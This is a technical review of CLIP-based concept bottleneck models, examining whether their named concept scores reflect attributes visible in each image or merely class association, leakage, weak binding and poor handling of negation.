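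They also propose a check that requires no training, based on the idea that a relevant list should have a few concepts that stand out in each image. The check standardises the concept scores, takes the 100 highest for an image, turns them into probabilities $p_j$ with a softmax and computes the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{100}p_j\log p_j$$

The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 if all 100 are equal. With SAIL on ImageNet100, the average entropy is 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings.

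The check fails with CLIP. GPT-3's concepts and Roman law both have an entropy of 4.48 on ImageNet100. On CUB, Roman law has a lower entropy (4.42) than the dataset's own bird attributes (4.46), so it would count as the more suitable list for describing birds. Tapli and colleagues write that the measure separates relevant from irrelevant concepts consistently across models, but their results for CLIP don't support this, because CLIP's scores are too close together for the entropy to reveal much.

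### When leakage is useful

Most work on concept bottlenecks treats leakage as a fault to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some of it is necessary, because concept lists are almost never complete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model that knows only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. A list is complete if, once the concepts are known, the image holds no further information about the class:

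$$I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0$$

Here $X$ is the image, $Y$ its class and $C$ its true concept labels. The mutual information $I$ measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage must lose accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga tests this with models that learn from human concept labels rather than CLIP scores. On CUB with only 22 concepts, a bottleneck designed to prevent leakage reaches 47.61% accuracy. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed neurons reaches 73.31%. Both models predict the concepts about equally well.

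The defence covers only what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage, which must meet two conditions. First, the representation must contain the class information that the concept list lacks. Second, each concept must have its own component, separate from that extra information, that is about as useful for recognising the class as the true concept label. A user can then correct a concept without disturbing anything else.

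To encourage this, training adds a penalty for classification errors that remain after every concept is set to its true value. With this penalty, the model with 500 unnamed neurons improves when a user corrects its concepts. On average, it also shares 4.31 of its five largest weights for a class with the model without leakage, compared with 2.01 when trained without the penalty. Two training runs of the model without leakage share 4.45.

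Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the overlap suggests that the leaky model uses concepts in a similar way, and asks why it should count as less interpretable. One answer is that five weights can match while hundreds of smaller ones decide the prediction, as the pruning test on CUB showed for Label-free CBM. The 500 unnamed neurons raise accuracy by about 26 points, so the model would have misidentified many birds using the named concepts alone. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but points out that a model without leakage offers an equally partial one and is much less accurate.

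*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion. Ordinary training requires each component to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. At the extreme, the component for "curved beak" could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement. Changing that component would then change much more than the beak.

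Their remedy is to penalise any information a component carries about the image beyond its concept label. For a binary concept, the penalty pulls the component towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If training succeeds completely, two birds with curved beaks get the same distribution of values for "curved beak" whatever their species. This removes the leaked information, but the model then cannot make up for a missing concept.

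The disagreement is mainly about whether a model may use unnamed information at all. The goal of both approaches is a named component that a user can change without changing something else. A raw CLIP score for "curved beak" is not such a component, because it mixes whatever CLIP associates with the phrase into a single number. Both remedies also rely on human labels to establish what belongs to the concept, and a label-free bottleneck has none. The defence of leakage therefore supports adding separate features to a CLIP-based model, marking them as unnamed, and showing how much they contribute to each prediction, but it gives no reason to trust the names on scores that already contain leaked information.

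## Class similarity in place of the named attribute

The class of an image is the information most likely to leak into a CLIP concept score. A photograph of a flamingo may score high on "pink feathers" because the image encoder responds to pink feathers, or because it recognises a flamingo and the phrase suits flamingos. Both explanations predict a high score for ordinary flamingo photographs, but they predict different scores for a white flamingo or one whose feathers are hidden behind a wall.

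### The class term and the image term

The score is a dot product, so it splits exactly into a part that belongs to the class and a part that belongs to the photograph. Let $\mu_c$ be the average image vector over all photographs of class $c$, and let $r_I$ be the difference between this photograph's vector and that average:

$$f(I)=\mu_c+r_I \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad s(I,T)=\mu_c\cdot g(T)+r_I\cdot g(T)$$

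The class term $\mu_c\cdot g(T)$ is the score's class association, and it is the same for every photograph of the class. The image term $r_I\cdot g(T)$ averages to zero over the class. Whether a particular curlew's beak is visible can therefore affect only the image term.

In the following invented example, CLIP scores three photographs on "curved beak":

| Photograph | Curved beak visible | Class term | Image term | Score |
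|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curlew in profile | Yes | 17.0 | +0.4 | 17.4 |
| Curlew asleep, beak under its wing | No | 17.0 | −0.4 | 16.6 |
| Sparrow in profile | No | 14.0 | +0.8 | 14.8 |

The image term separates the two curlews correctly. But the sleeping curlew still scores much higher than the sparrow, so any cut-off between 14.8 and 16.6 would mark its hidden beak as present.

A large class term can have a sound visual basis. If most photographs of curlews show the beak, the beak probably helps raise the average, but the term provides no information about the individual photograph.

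Training a classifier on class labels rewards the class term, because every photograph of a species has the same label and the image term acts mostly as noise. Concept selection methods also favor the class term. LaBo and the selection method of Ma and colleagues both average a phrase's scores over the images of each class before comparing classes, which removes the image term completely.

The same point applies to *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*. Without class names in the prompts, GPT-3's descriptors reach 15.5% accuracy on ImageNet with the ResNet50 version of CLIP. Using ImageNet's training images to choose five attributes per class from the same pool raises this to 19.4%. The paper concludes that CLIP can score the presence of attributes without a class name in the prompt. But the selection method uses the weights of a linear classifier trained on class labels,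 so differences between class terms would be enough to produce the gain.

### Photographs of one class with and without the concept

Isolating the image term requires comparing photographs of the same class. Kazmierczak and colleagues did this with triplets of two classes and a concept that belongs to only one of them, such as "tiger cat", "gondola" and "tail". For each triplet they sampled three groups of images: tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas. They repeated the random sampling ten times and averaged the concept's scores over each group.

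They used ten triplets each for ImageNet and CUB and nine for MonumAI, a collection of monuments in four architectural styles with labels for structural elements such as pointed arches. In the table, the presence gap is the difference between the two groups from the same class, and the class gap is the difference between the two groups that lack the concept. All scores are multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class | Presence gap | Class gap | Failure rate |
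|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | −0.03 | 2.88 | 50% |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.07 | 1.38 | 40% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.17 | 4.36 | 40% |

On CUB, the bird dataset, changing the species moves the score by almost three points, while the presence of the concept makes no measurable difference. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the group without the concept has the higher average score. If scores were unrelated to the concept's presence, this rate would be 50%, as it is on CUB. The rate is 40% on the other two datasets, but with so few triplets, that isn't clearly better than chance.

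Kazmierczak and colleagues also report how well the score ranks individual images, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing. When both images come from the same class, raw CLIP scores reach 0.550 on MonumAI, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.485 on CUB, which is no better than chance on two of the three datasets. Subtracting the class average from every score would not improve these rankings, because the class term already cancels when images of the same class are compared.

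Vague wording could explain some of the failure, but it can't be the main cause. The ImageNet concepts are bare part names such as "paw", "wheel" and "key", and "key" could also refer to a door key. The CUB concepts, such as "brown streaks on the chest" and "black wingtips", are more specific and resemble the phrases in real concept bottlenecks, yet they show the smallest presence gap of all.

Averages can also hide differences between phrases, because a positive gap for one phrase and a negative gap for another would cancel out in the table. The scores vary widely, with spreads of 1.4 to 2.8 points around the averages, so even the largest presence gap is only about a tenth of the spread. A test of this size could miss a small real effect, but such an effect would be of little use for interpreting the score of one photograph.

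The CUB labels are also uncertain, because an object detector decided which photographs show the concept. If the detector were wrong for a fifth of the photographs in each group, the measured gap would shrink to 60% of the real one. One concept, "white body with gray wings" for the ring-billed gull, fits most adults of the species, so the detector may have simply missed it in many of the "absent" photographs. Another triplet treats "brown or grayish body" as absent from the Rock Wren, a greyish-brown bird. That error would make the class gap smaller.

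Framing is a more serious problem. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the images without the concept include many more close-ups, which tend to raise scores. A tiger cat often lacks a visible tail because its face fills the picture. If a visible tail and a close-up each added half a point, the two effects would cancel and the presence gap would be zero. The test therefore doesn't prove that CLIP ignores tails, but it does count against the presence claim in practice, because someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a visible tail or a close-up of the face raised it.

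The class gap comes from comparing very different classes, a tiger cat with a gondola and an Orchard Oriole with a Least Auklet (a small seabird). The class terms would probably differ much less between two similar warblers.

### What text alone could supply

The class term may come partly from text. CLIP's training moves photographs towards their captions, and captions often name what the photograph shows. The average vector for curlew photographs should therefore lie near the vector of "A photo of a curlew." The following split illustrates the consequence and is not a published result:

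$$\mu_c=m+\alpha\,g(T_c)+e_c$$

Here $m$ is an offset that all images share because of the modality gap, $T_c$ is the class prompt, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $e_c$ is whatever the photographs of the class add beyond its name. The class term for a concept phrase $d$ is then

$$\mu_c\cdot g(d)=m\cdot g(d)+\alpha\,g(T_c)\cdot g(d)+e_c\cdot g(d)$$

The first part is the same for every class, so it cancels when a classifier compares classes. The second part is the similarity between the class prompt and the phrase, which can be computed without images. Only the third part depends on how curlews look in ways the text encoder doesn't already link to their name.

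One could measure how much of a label-free bottleneck can be reproduced from text alone by computing the similarity between every class prompt and every concept phrase, then comparing the results with the average scores of real photographs. The most informative cases would be those where text and photographs disagree, such as the "webbed feet" that GPT-3 listed for Peking duck. If photographs of the dish scored higher on "webbed feet" than photographs of other roasted meat, the likely reason would be the dish's name.

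Some published explanations already depend on this kind of similarity. In their analysis of CLIP, Sammani and Deligiannis extract two lists of phrases for each prediction. The first comes from image regions. The second contains the descriptors whose text vectors lie closest to the prompt for the predicted class, so it is identical for every photograph that CLIP assigns to that class. A user who saw only the second list would learn what CLIP associates with the class name, but nothing about the photograph. Sammani and Deligiannis present this list as a description of the text encoder and measure how much it overlaps with the list from the image.

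Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, go further and build a bottleneck that learns from class names alone. They take an ordinary image classifier, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a separate text encoder. They then train a small network to turn the classifier's image features into vectors in the text encoder's space, so that the vectors' similarities to 1,000 prompts of the form "an image of a goldfish" reproduce the classifier's own probabilities. The converted ResNet-50 recognises 75.80% of ImageNet's test images, compared with 76.13% for the original.

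The concepts are the 20,000 most common English words. The score of a word is the similarity between its text vector and the converted image vector. The final layer needs no training, because the weight of a word for a class is the similarity between the word and the class prompt. If $\tilde f$ is the converted image vector, $C$ the table of word vectors and $U$ the table of class prompt vectors, the class scores are

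$$\tilde f\,C^{\top}C\,U^{\top}$$

So the step from concepts to classes uses only text. Sammani and colleagues report that their bottlenecks are more accurate than earlier ones that rely on CLIP and train a final layer with class labels.

The concept scores also depend on the class names. Suppose the vector of the word "fins" is a mixture of the prompt vectors $u_1,\dots,u_{1000}$, with coefficients $\beta_k$. Then its score for an image is

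$$\tilde f\cdot\Big(\sum_k\beta_k u_k\Big)=\sum_k\beta_k\,(\tilde f\cdot u_k)$$

which is a fixed combination of the image's similarities to the 1,000 classes. If the text vectors have fewer than 1,000 entries and the prompts point in enough different directions, every word has such a mixture. Two photographs with the same class similarities must then get the same score for "fins", even if one shows the fins and the other doesn't.

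The similarities to all 1,000 classes can still contain some visual information. A photograph that slightly resembles many kinds of fish may well show fins. Sammani and colleagues similarly interpret the results as a sign that the small network generalises to words related to the class names. But the text encoder determines which words count as related, and there are no images labelled "fins" to correct it.

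CLIP could do better than this, because its training captions mention many attributes as well as names. The bottleneck of Sammani and colleagues shows that a concept bottleneck can be very accurate when its concept scores contain only class information and its weights come from text. A CLIP-based bottleneck could therefore be accurate for the same reason, but this result doesn't measure how far CLIP relies on text association.

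### Why deleting class names does not remove the association

Label-free CBM filters out near-copies of class names, using a text-similarity cut-off of 0.85. Sammani and colleagues are stricter. For the class "tiger shark", they delete "tiger" and "shark", broader terms such as "fish" and "animal", the names of related species, and synonyms.

These filters prevent explanations like "this is a car because it is a car". They can't remove class association, because every remaining phrase still has some similarity to the class. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the class prompt for "goldfish" has the vector $(1, 0)$ and the words "fins" and "freshwater" have the vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. Both have a similarity of 0.6 to "goldfish" and pass the filter easily. Now take an image vector of $(1, 0)$, which contains the class and nothing else. Both words score 0.6, and with text similarities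 as weights, the score for "goldfish" is

$$0.6\times0.6+0.6\times0.6=0.72$$

For another class, whose prompt vector is $(0, 1)$, the weights are 0.8 and −0.8, and the score is zero. The bottleneck classifies the goldfish correctly, and its explanation lists "fins" and "freshwater" although the image vector contains no separate information about either.

Deleting several dozen words matters even less when there are 20,000, because $C^{\top}C$ in the formula above is a sum with one term per word, and the deleted words contribute only a tiny part of it.

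A stricter cut-off would eventually weaken the association, but it would also remove good concepts such as "brown head with white stripes", which is similar to the names of certain sparrows because it describes them. The similarity between two phrases can't show whether CLIP's score for an image depends on the stripes or on the species.

### Putting the true attributes in place of CLIP's scores

If a classifier learned to use CLIP's scores as information about attributes, it should also work when given the true attributes. Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022) tested this on CUB in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* They trained a linear classifier to predict the species in each photograph from CLIP ViT-B/32's scores on prompts such as "a photo of bird whose bill shape is needle". At test time, they replaced the scores with the true attributes, coded as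 ones and zeros.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on 200 species |
|---|---|---|
| True attributes | True attributes | 98.0% |
| CLIP's scores | CLIP's scores | 52.6% |
| CLIP's scores | CLIP's scores, with the species' true attributes set to one | 32.9% |
| CLIP's scores | True attributes only | 8.0% |

The classifier performs far worse when given correct information about the bird. Yun and colleagues conclude that it relies on scores for attributes the species doesn't have. They illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier for the red-winged blackbird, which is often photographed against leaves. That classifier gives the concept "green" a positive weight and fails when someone enters the bird's actual colours.

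The drop to 8.0% probably exaggerates the problem. CLIP's scores have a different baseline and spread for every phrase, and the classifier's weights were fitted to those scores. Zeros and ones are unlike any scores in its training data, so even scores that followed the attributes perfectly could fail this test. A fairer test would replace each one with the average CLIP score of photographs that have the attribute, and each zero with the average for photographs that don't.

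The mismatch in scale doesn't always hurt the results. Yun and colleagues ran the same test on MIT-States, a dataset of objects in particular states, such as "ripe apple". With true labels, a measure that combines accuracy on familiar and new combinations of object and state rose from 6.9 to 30.0 out of 100.

The classifier's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on the replacement. For each species, Yun and colleagues measured what share of the largest weights belong to attributes the species really has. The share is 37.6% when the classifier is trained on CLIP's scores and 96.5% when it is trained on true attributes. With CLIP's scores on MIT-States, the correct object (such as "apple") has the largest weight among objects in 68.5% of cases, but the correct state (such as "ripe") has the largest weight among states in only 34.3%.

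Small body parts don't seem to be the main difficulty, because the match is better for the colour of the nape (56.4%) than for that of the much larger wings (41.7%).

Yun and colleagues give each species one attribute list, chosen by majority vote over its photographs. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same "true attributes", whether or not the part is visible, and the 98.0% mostly shows that the 200 species have distinguishable lists. The experiment can't test the presence claim for individual photographs, but it raises a different doubt, that a large class association need not match the facts about the species. A user who reads the score for "red wing" as a statement about the typical blackbird, rather than about the individual photograph, may still be wrong.

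### Deleting the region that shows the concept

Photographs with and without a visible beak also differ in pose and framing. Editing the beak out of a photograph avoids this problem because everything else stays the same. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) set every pixel in a concept's region to zero and measured how much of the concept score remained.

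Jeon and colleagues use concepts that combine an attribute with a part, such as "striped blue wing". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labeled the concepts in each photograph, and the researchers drew boxes around the parts. They compared Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and their own model, which they trained to predict each concept from the matching region. The scores come from trained concept layers and are not raw CLIP similarities, but Label-free CBM's layer is trained to copy CLIP. On CUB, Label-free CBM keeps 87.17% of its score after the deletion, compared with 90.36% for VLG-CBM and 79.25% for the researchers' own model.

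On 398 kinds of animal from ImageNet, Label-free CBM keeps even more, at 93.59%. On photographs of skin diseases it keeps 80.86%.

These percentages make the scores look less sensitive than they are. Before the comparison, Jeon and colleagues apply a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and flattens differences near the top. They also report the average drop in points, and the two figures together allow a rough reconstruction of the values before the sigmoid:

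| Model on CUB | Score kept | Score before and after deletion | Value before the sigmoid | Drop in that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 87.17% | 0.86 → 0.75 | 1.8 → 1.1 | 40% |
| VLG-CBM | 90.36% | 0.90 → 0.81 | 2.1 → 1.4 | 33% |
| Jeon and colleagues' model | 79.25% | 0.85 → 0.68 | 1.8 → 0.7 | 58% |

The reconstruction is only approximate because it treats averages as if they described a single photograph. By this measure, deleting the part that the concept names removes about two fifths of Label-free CBM's output, so most of the output remains without it.

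Some of the drop may occur because a black rectangle over the wing makes the bird harder to recognise, which would lower the score of every concept associated with its class. Covering a region of the same size elsewhere on the bird would show how much of the drop is specific to the wing.

Jeon and colleagues also traced the scores back to the image with GradCAM, which uses gradients to highlight the regions that most influence an output. For Label-free CBM on CUB, the highlighted area includes the named part for 65.34% of concepts. For VLG-CBM, the figure is 53.81%, even though an object detector supplied its training labels. For car models, where the parts are bumpers and grilles, the figures fall to 38.30% and 20.87%.

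*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* projects CLIP's features for small image patches into a space of named concepts, and reports a more favourable result. For photographs of the Indigo Bunting, the strongest response to "a blue-gray body" falls inside the reference region in 96.7% of cases. This result covers only one species, and because the body takes up most of a bird, a score that responded to the bunting as a whole would also peak there. A score that relied on class association would be less likely to pass the same test with "a blue-gray beak".

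### When class association is harmless

If a user wants to know what is typical of a class, the class term is the right quantity. For someone who sorts an unlabelled archive by "webbed feet" to find water birds, the score works equally well if it follows ducks and gulls instead of their feet. A score for the class also serves as a score for the attribute, and vice versa, when every image of the class visibly shows the attribute, as with wheels in complete side views of cars, provided the association is correct for that class.

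The substitution fails on atypical individuals. Male and female birds of a species often differ in colour, and young birds may resemble neither, yet the class term adds the same amount to all their scores for "a red head". Drawings are an extreme case. Every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch, a dataset of drawings of ImageNet's classes, is colourless, while GPT-3 describes strawberries as red. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* argues that such descriptors count against the strawberries in this dataset. Adding GPT-3's descriptors to the class names still raises overall accuracy on the drawings, from 31.58% to 33.75%. Comparing the "red" scores of strawberry and lemon drawings would be a clean test of class association, because neither contains any red.

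Occlusion causes the same error on typical individuals. A woodpecker behind a trunk may have only its tail visible. If CLIP still recognises the bird as a woodpecker, the score for "long pointed beak" can be high, and the explanation will include a beak that isn't visible in the photograph.

Class association also makes explanations of wrong predictions more convincing than they should be. When CLIP mistakes a female blackbird for a thrush, the same mistake raises the scores of all the concepts CLIP associates with thrushes. The user sees "spotted breast", "brown back" and "slender beak" as three separate reasons for the prediction, but all three scores may reflect only the bird's overall resemblance to a thrush.

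This problem affects manual corrections most. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, explain that if the "curved beak" score follows the species, the final layer learns to treat it as evidence for the species, so a person who corrects it after looking at the beak enters a value with a different meaning. In the sleeping curlew example, suppose the standardised score for "curved beak" is +2 and its weight towards "curlew" is 0.8 (both numbers are invented). The user sees no beak and lowers the score to −1, which reduces the total for "curlew" by 2.4. If the next species was less than 2.4 behind, this honest correction turns a right answer into a wrong one.

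Successful corrections are weak evidence against this problem. The "hat" correction by Oikarinen and colleagues, which changed a prediction from "poke bonnet" to "strainer", should work whether the score measures hats in the image or how much the image resembles a class of hats. A correction can distinguish these explanations only when the class is correct but the attribute is missing from the image.

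## Why CLIP ties attributes to objects and context

Whether CLIP's scores distinguish the beak from the bird depends on what its training rewards.

### The contrastive loss

CLIP learns to match images and captions within a batch by minimising a contrastive loss. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ik}$ be the similarity of image $i$ and caption $k$. The loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{100\,s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_{ik}}}+\log\frac{e^{100\,s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_{ki}}}\right]$$

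The left-hand logarithm scores the choice of a caption for image $i$, and the right-hand one scores the choice of an image for caption $i$. No term compares one image with another or one caption with another. *IsoCLIP* (2026) links this omission to CLIP's weaker results when an image is used to search for images, or text to search for text.

What CLIP has to learn depends on the other captions in the batch. Suppose a photograph of a curlew has a similarity score, after multiplying by 100, of 27 with its own caption, "a curlew with a curved beak", 17 with a caption about waffles and 16 with one about a bus. The left-hand part of the loss for this photograph is about 0.00006. If the encoders learned to detect the beak and this raised the correct score to 28, the loss would fall by only 0.00004.

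If we add the caption "a curlew with its beak under its wing", which belongs to another photograph but also scores 27, the loss rises to 0.69. One extra point for the correct caption then lowers the loss by 0.38, about ten thousand times as much as before. Researchers call such a caption a hard negative. Without hard negatives, identifying the object is usually enough to pick the correct caption, and detecting the beak separately lowers the loss by almost nothing.

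In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how much detail a model needs to match images with captions. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard retrieval datasets, where a model has to find the right caption among those of 1,000 or 5,000 images. Most models, including CLIP, did only slightly worse with the shuffled captions. A model can therefore reach a low contrastive loss without using word order, although this doesn't prove that CLIP's training discards it.

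### Captions leave most attributes out

A photograph of a curlew shows the beak, legs, light and mud, but its caption may mention only the curlew. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call this difference information imbalance in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. The image encoder produces its vector without the caption, so it does best on average by giving most weight to what captions usually mention.

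A two-dimensional example, which is not from their paper, shows the effect on a concept score. The first entry of each vector stands for "curlew" and the second for "visible curved beak". A caption that names only the bird has the vector $(1, 0)$, and one that also mentions the beak has $(0.71, 0.71)$. The image vector has length 1 and is trained to maximise its average similarity with the captions of curlews whose beak is visible. The phrase "curved beak" has the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points partly towards "curlew" because the phrase mostly accompanied pictures of such birds in training.

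| Share of captions that mention the beak | Beak entry of the image vector | Score for "curved beak", beak visible | Score for "curved beak", beak hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

If captions rarely mention a bird's beak, hiding the beak barely changes the score, which depends almost entirely on the species. Kazmierczak and colleagues found this pattern in bird photographs, and they cite information imbalance as a proposed cause of CLIP's false detections. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) describes a related effect, in which the word "yellow" can partly stand in for the object "lemon". The effect was especially strong in models trained with a contrastive loss.

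Schrodi and colleagues measured the bias towards objects by comparing how strongly objects and attributes affect the similarity of two images:

$$\mathrm{MOAD}=\frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left(\mathrm{sim}_o^+-\mathrm{sim}_o^-\right)-\frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\left(\mathrm{sim}_a^+-\mathrm{sim}_a^-\right)$$

$O$ is the set of objects and $A$ is the set of attributes. $\mathrm{sim}_o^+$ is the average similarity between images that share object $o$, and $\mathrm{sim}_o^-$ is the average similarity between images that don't. The attribute terms are defined the same way. A positive value means that sharing an object makes two images more similar than sharing an attribute does. Schrodi and colleagues analysed 98 contrastive models in total and found positive values for most of those they measured.

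The tie between attributes and objects depends on how likely a caption is to mention something that its image shows, not on how rare attribute words are. In LAION-2B, a web dataset used to train CLIP models, captions mention attributes more often than objects. But "red" can be a very common word even if most captions of red things omit it.

To test this, Schrodi and colleagues trained models on images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other properties. For each of five models, they chose a different property to mention in every caption, and the model became biased towards that property. When they instead mentioned more of the properties in each caption, the object bias and the modality gap shrank and accuracy rose. On real photographs, cutting captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the modality gap.

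These experiments are also evidence against Liang and colleagues' explanation that the modality gap exists before training and the loss preserves it, because training with complete captions closed even a large initial gap. Schrodi and colleagues argue that incomplete captions limit how similar a matching pair can become, so training lowers the loss by moving mismatched pairs further apart, which separates all images from all texts.

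Reducing object bias does not by itself make attribute scores accurate. Across the models they tested, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object bias and attribute accuracy. Models that recognised objects better also tended to recognise attributes better.

### Red cubes and blue spheres

Binding is the assignment of attributes to the right objects. A text encoder that simply added up word vectors could not represent it:

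$$g(\text{red cube and blue sphere})=v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{and}}+v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{sphere}}=g(\text{blue cube and red sphere})$$

Suppose the five words contribute 5, 7, 1, 4 and 6 points to the score of an image. Both captions then score 23, whichever objects the image shows. A model that adds up word scores like this is called a bag of words because it ignores their order.

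The same problem can affect a single concept. If word vectors are added together, the score for "a red head" is the score for "red" plus the score for "head", so a bird with red wings and a brown head could score as high as one with a red head. Many of CUB's attributes combine a colour with a body part.

CLIP comes close to this behaviour when it compares images with text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested it on images paired with two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP picked the correct caption in 62% of 28,748 tests, where guessing gives 50%. BLIP, a model that can process image and text together, reached 88%. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports accuracies between 50% and 58% for CLIP on three datasets of computer-generated scenes with two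 objects.

However, adding together vectors for separate properties only partly reproduces CLIP's vectors. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) approximated the vectors of two-object scenes by adding one vector for each property, such as a colour or a shape. The sums explained up to 84% of the variation between text vectors and 71% between image vectors. With one vector for each complete object, such as "red cube", the figures rose to 92% and 84%. The difference could reflect information about which properties belong together.

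### Negated phrases

People seldom write captions about what a picture lacks, so learning the word "no" does little to reduce CLIP's contrastive loss. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, report that CLIP gives "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector. They also tested whether models could pick the right description of an image from four options. On one dataset, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct option was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative.

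A tendency to ignore "not" would explain accuracy far below the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose an image shows a dog and no cat. "This image does not include a cat" is true, but CLIP would pick the false sentence "This image does not include a dog" because the word "dog" matches the image. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often made this mistake.

Larger versions of CLIP did no better on the test, and neither did SigLIP. Two medical models lost 15.8% and 33.2% in accuracy on chest X-rays when they had to distinguish the presence of a condition from its absence.

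A concept list should therefore avoid phrases such as "no crest", because their scores may rise for birds with a crest. A trained final layer could correct for this with a negative weight, which would preserve accuracy but reverse the meaning of the explanation. NOT in Label-free CBM's explanations doesn't have this problem, because the method scores an affirmative phrase and adds NOT when the score is low.

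CLIP's text encoder does process negation to some extent. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) traced this processing to particular parts of the encoder. *Not Just What's There* (2026) plots the text vectors of pairs such as "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman". The vectors in each pair lie close together, but the paper argues from the plots that a method could separate them. The plots are weak evidence for this because they flatten vectors that have hundreds of entries.

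Training on negated captions helps. Alhamoud and colleagues used a language model and an object detector to write negated captions for millions of images, then fine-tuned CLIP (continued its training) on them. Accuracy on one multiple-choice test rose from 39.2% to 47.3%, and to 54.4% when training also included multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on the original captions instead lowered accuracy to 34.7%, so the negated captions were responsible for the gain. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test's style, since the same language model helped write both the training and test captions.

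ConCLIP, an earlier attempt at such training, separates negated captions from affirmative ones but gives almost the same vector to all negated captions, whatever object they mention. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes negation as unresolved despite such training.

### What a trained probe can recover

An image vector can contain information about a concept even when comparing it with a phrase fails to detect that concept. In the dot product $f(I)\cdot g(T)$, the phrase vector $g(T)$ acts as the weights of a linear classifier. The text encoder produces these weights without fitting them to images with and without the concept. A probe instead fits weights $w$ to such images and computes $f(I)\cdot w$. If the probe succeeds where the phrase fails, the image vector contains the information but the phrase vector points in the wrong direction.

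Koishigarina and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of object to identify an attribute, such as its colour, in scenes with two objects. The test scenes used combinations of object and attribute that were absent from the training scenes. The probes were 95% to 99% accurate on image vectors and 99% to 100% accurate on text vectors, although CLIP's own scores were hardly any use for telling the right caption from one with the attributes swapped.

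The guessing rates they give for comparison, 12% and 25%, make this look more impressive than it is. A probe that knew which two colours were in the scene, but not which object had which, would be right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues provide a better control with encoders trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The case for binding is therefore stronger for images, where CLIP leads the control by about 30 points.

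A probe can also recover information that training did not put there, because even an untrained network with random weights passes on much of what is in a simple scene. Uselis and colleagues ran similar probes for complete objects on such networks. The probes reached 71% on image vectors and 60% on text vectors, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP.

Another experiment by Koishigarina and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. A probe had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so neither colour nor shape alone identified it. Accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while an untrained network and CLIP's own caption scores did no better than guessing. Crowded scenes do make the probes for individual attributes less accurate. On image vectors, their accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

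To bring the two kinds of vector into agreement, Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and trained one matrix $A$, using captions with swapped attributes as hard negatives. The new score is

$$s_A(I,T)=f(I)\cdot A\,g(T)$$

The matrix raised accuracy at choosing the right caption from 58% to 95% on one dataset of generated scenes, from 53% to 97% on another and from 50% to 94% on the third. The gain was much smaller, from 63% to 69%, on the swapped-attribute captions of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which describe real photographs. The matrix also slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary image classification.

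The experiment shows that the two encoders store binding differently and that a linear map, $A$, can correct much of the mismatch. The success of $A$ suggests that the fault lies in the text direction rather than the image representation, but it doesn't prove this, because multiplying the text vector by $A$ gives the same score as multiplying the image vector by the transpose of $A$.

Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its properties, then tested them on objects with new combinations of properties. The predicted image vectors usually contained the right properties, but probes identified the complete objects less than 20% of the time. These results suggest that the mismatch arises because CLIP's image encoder represents each combination in its own way, without a general rule that the text encoder could share.

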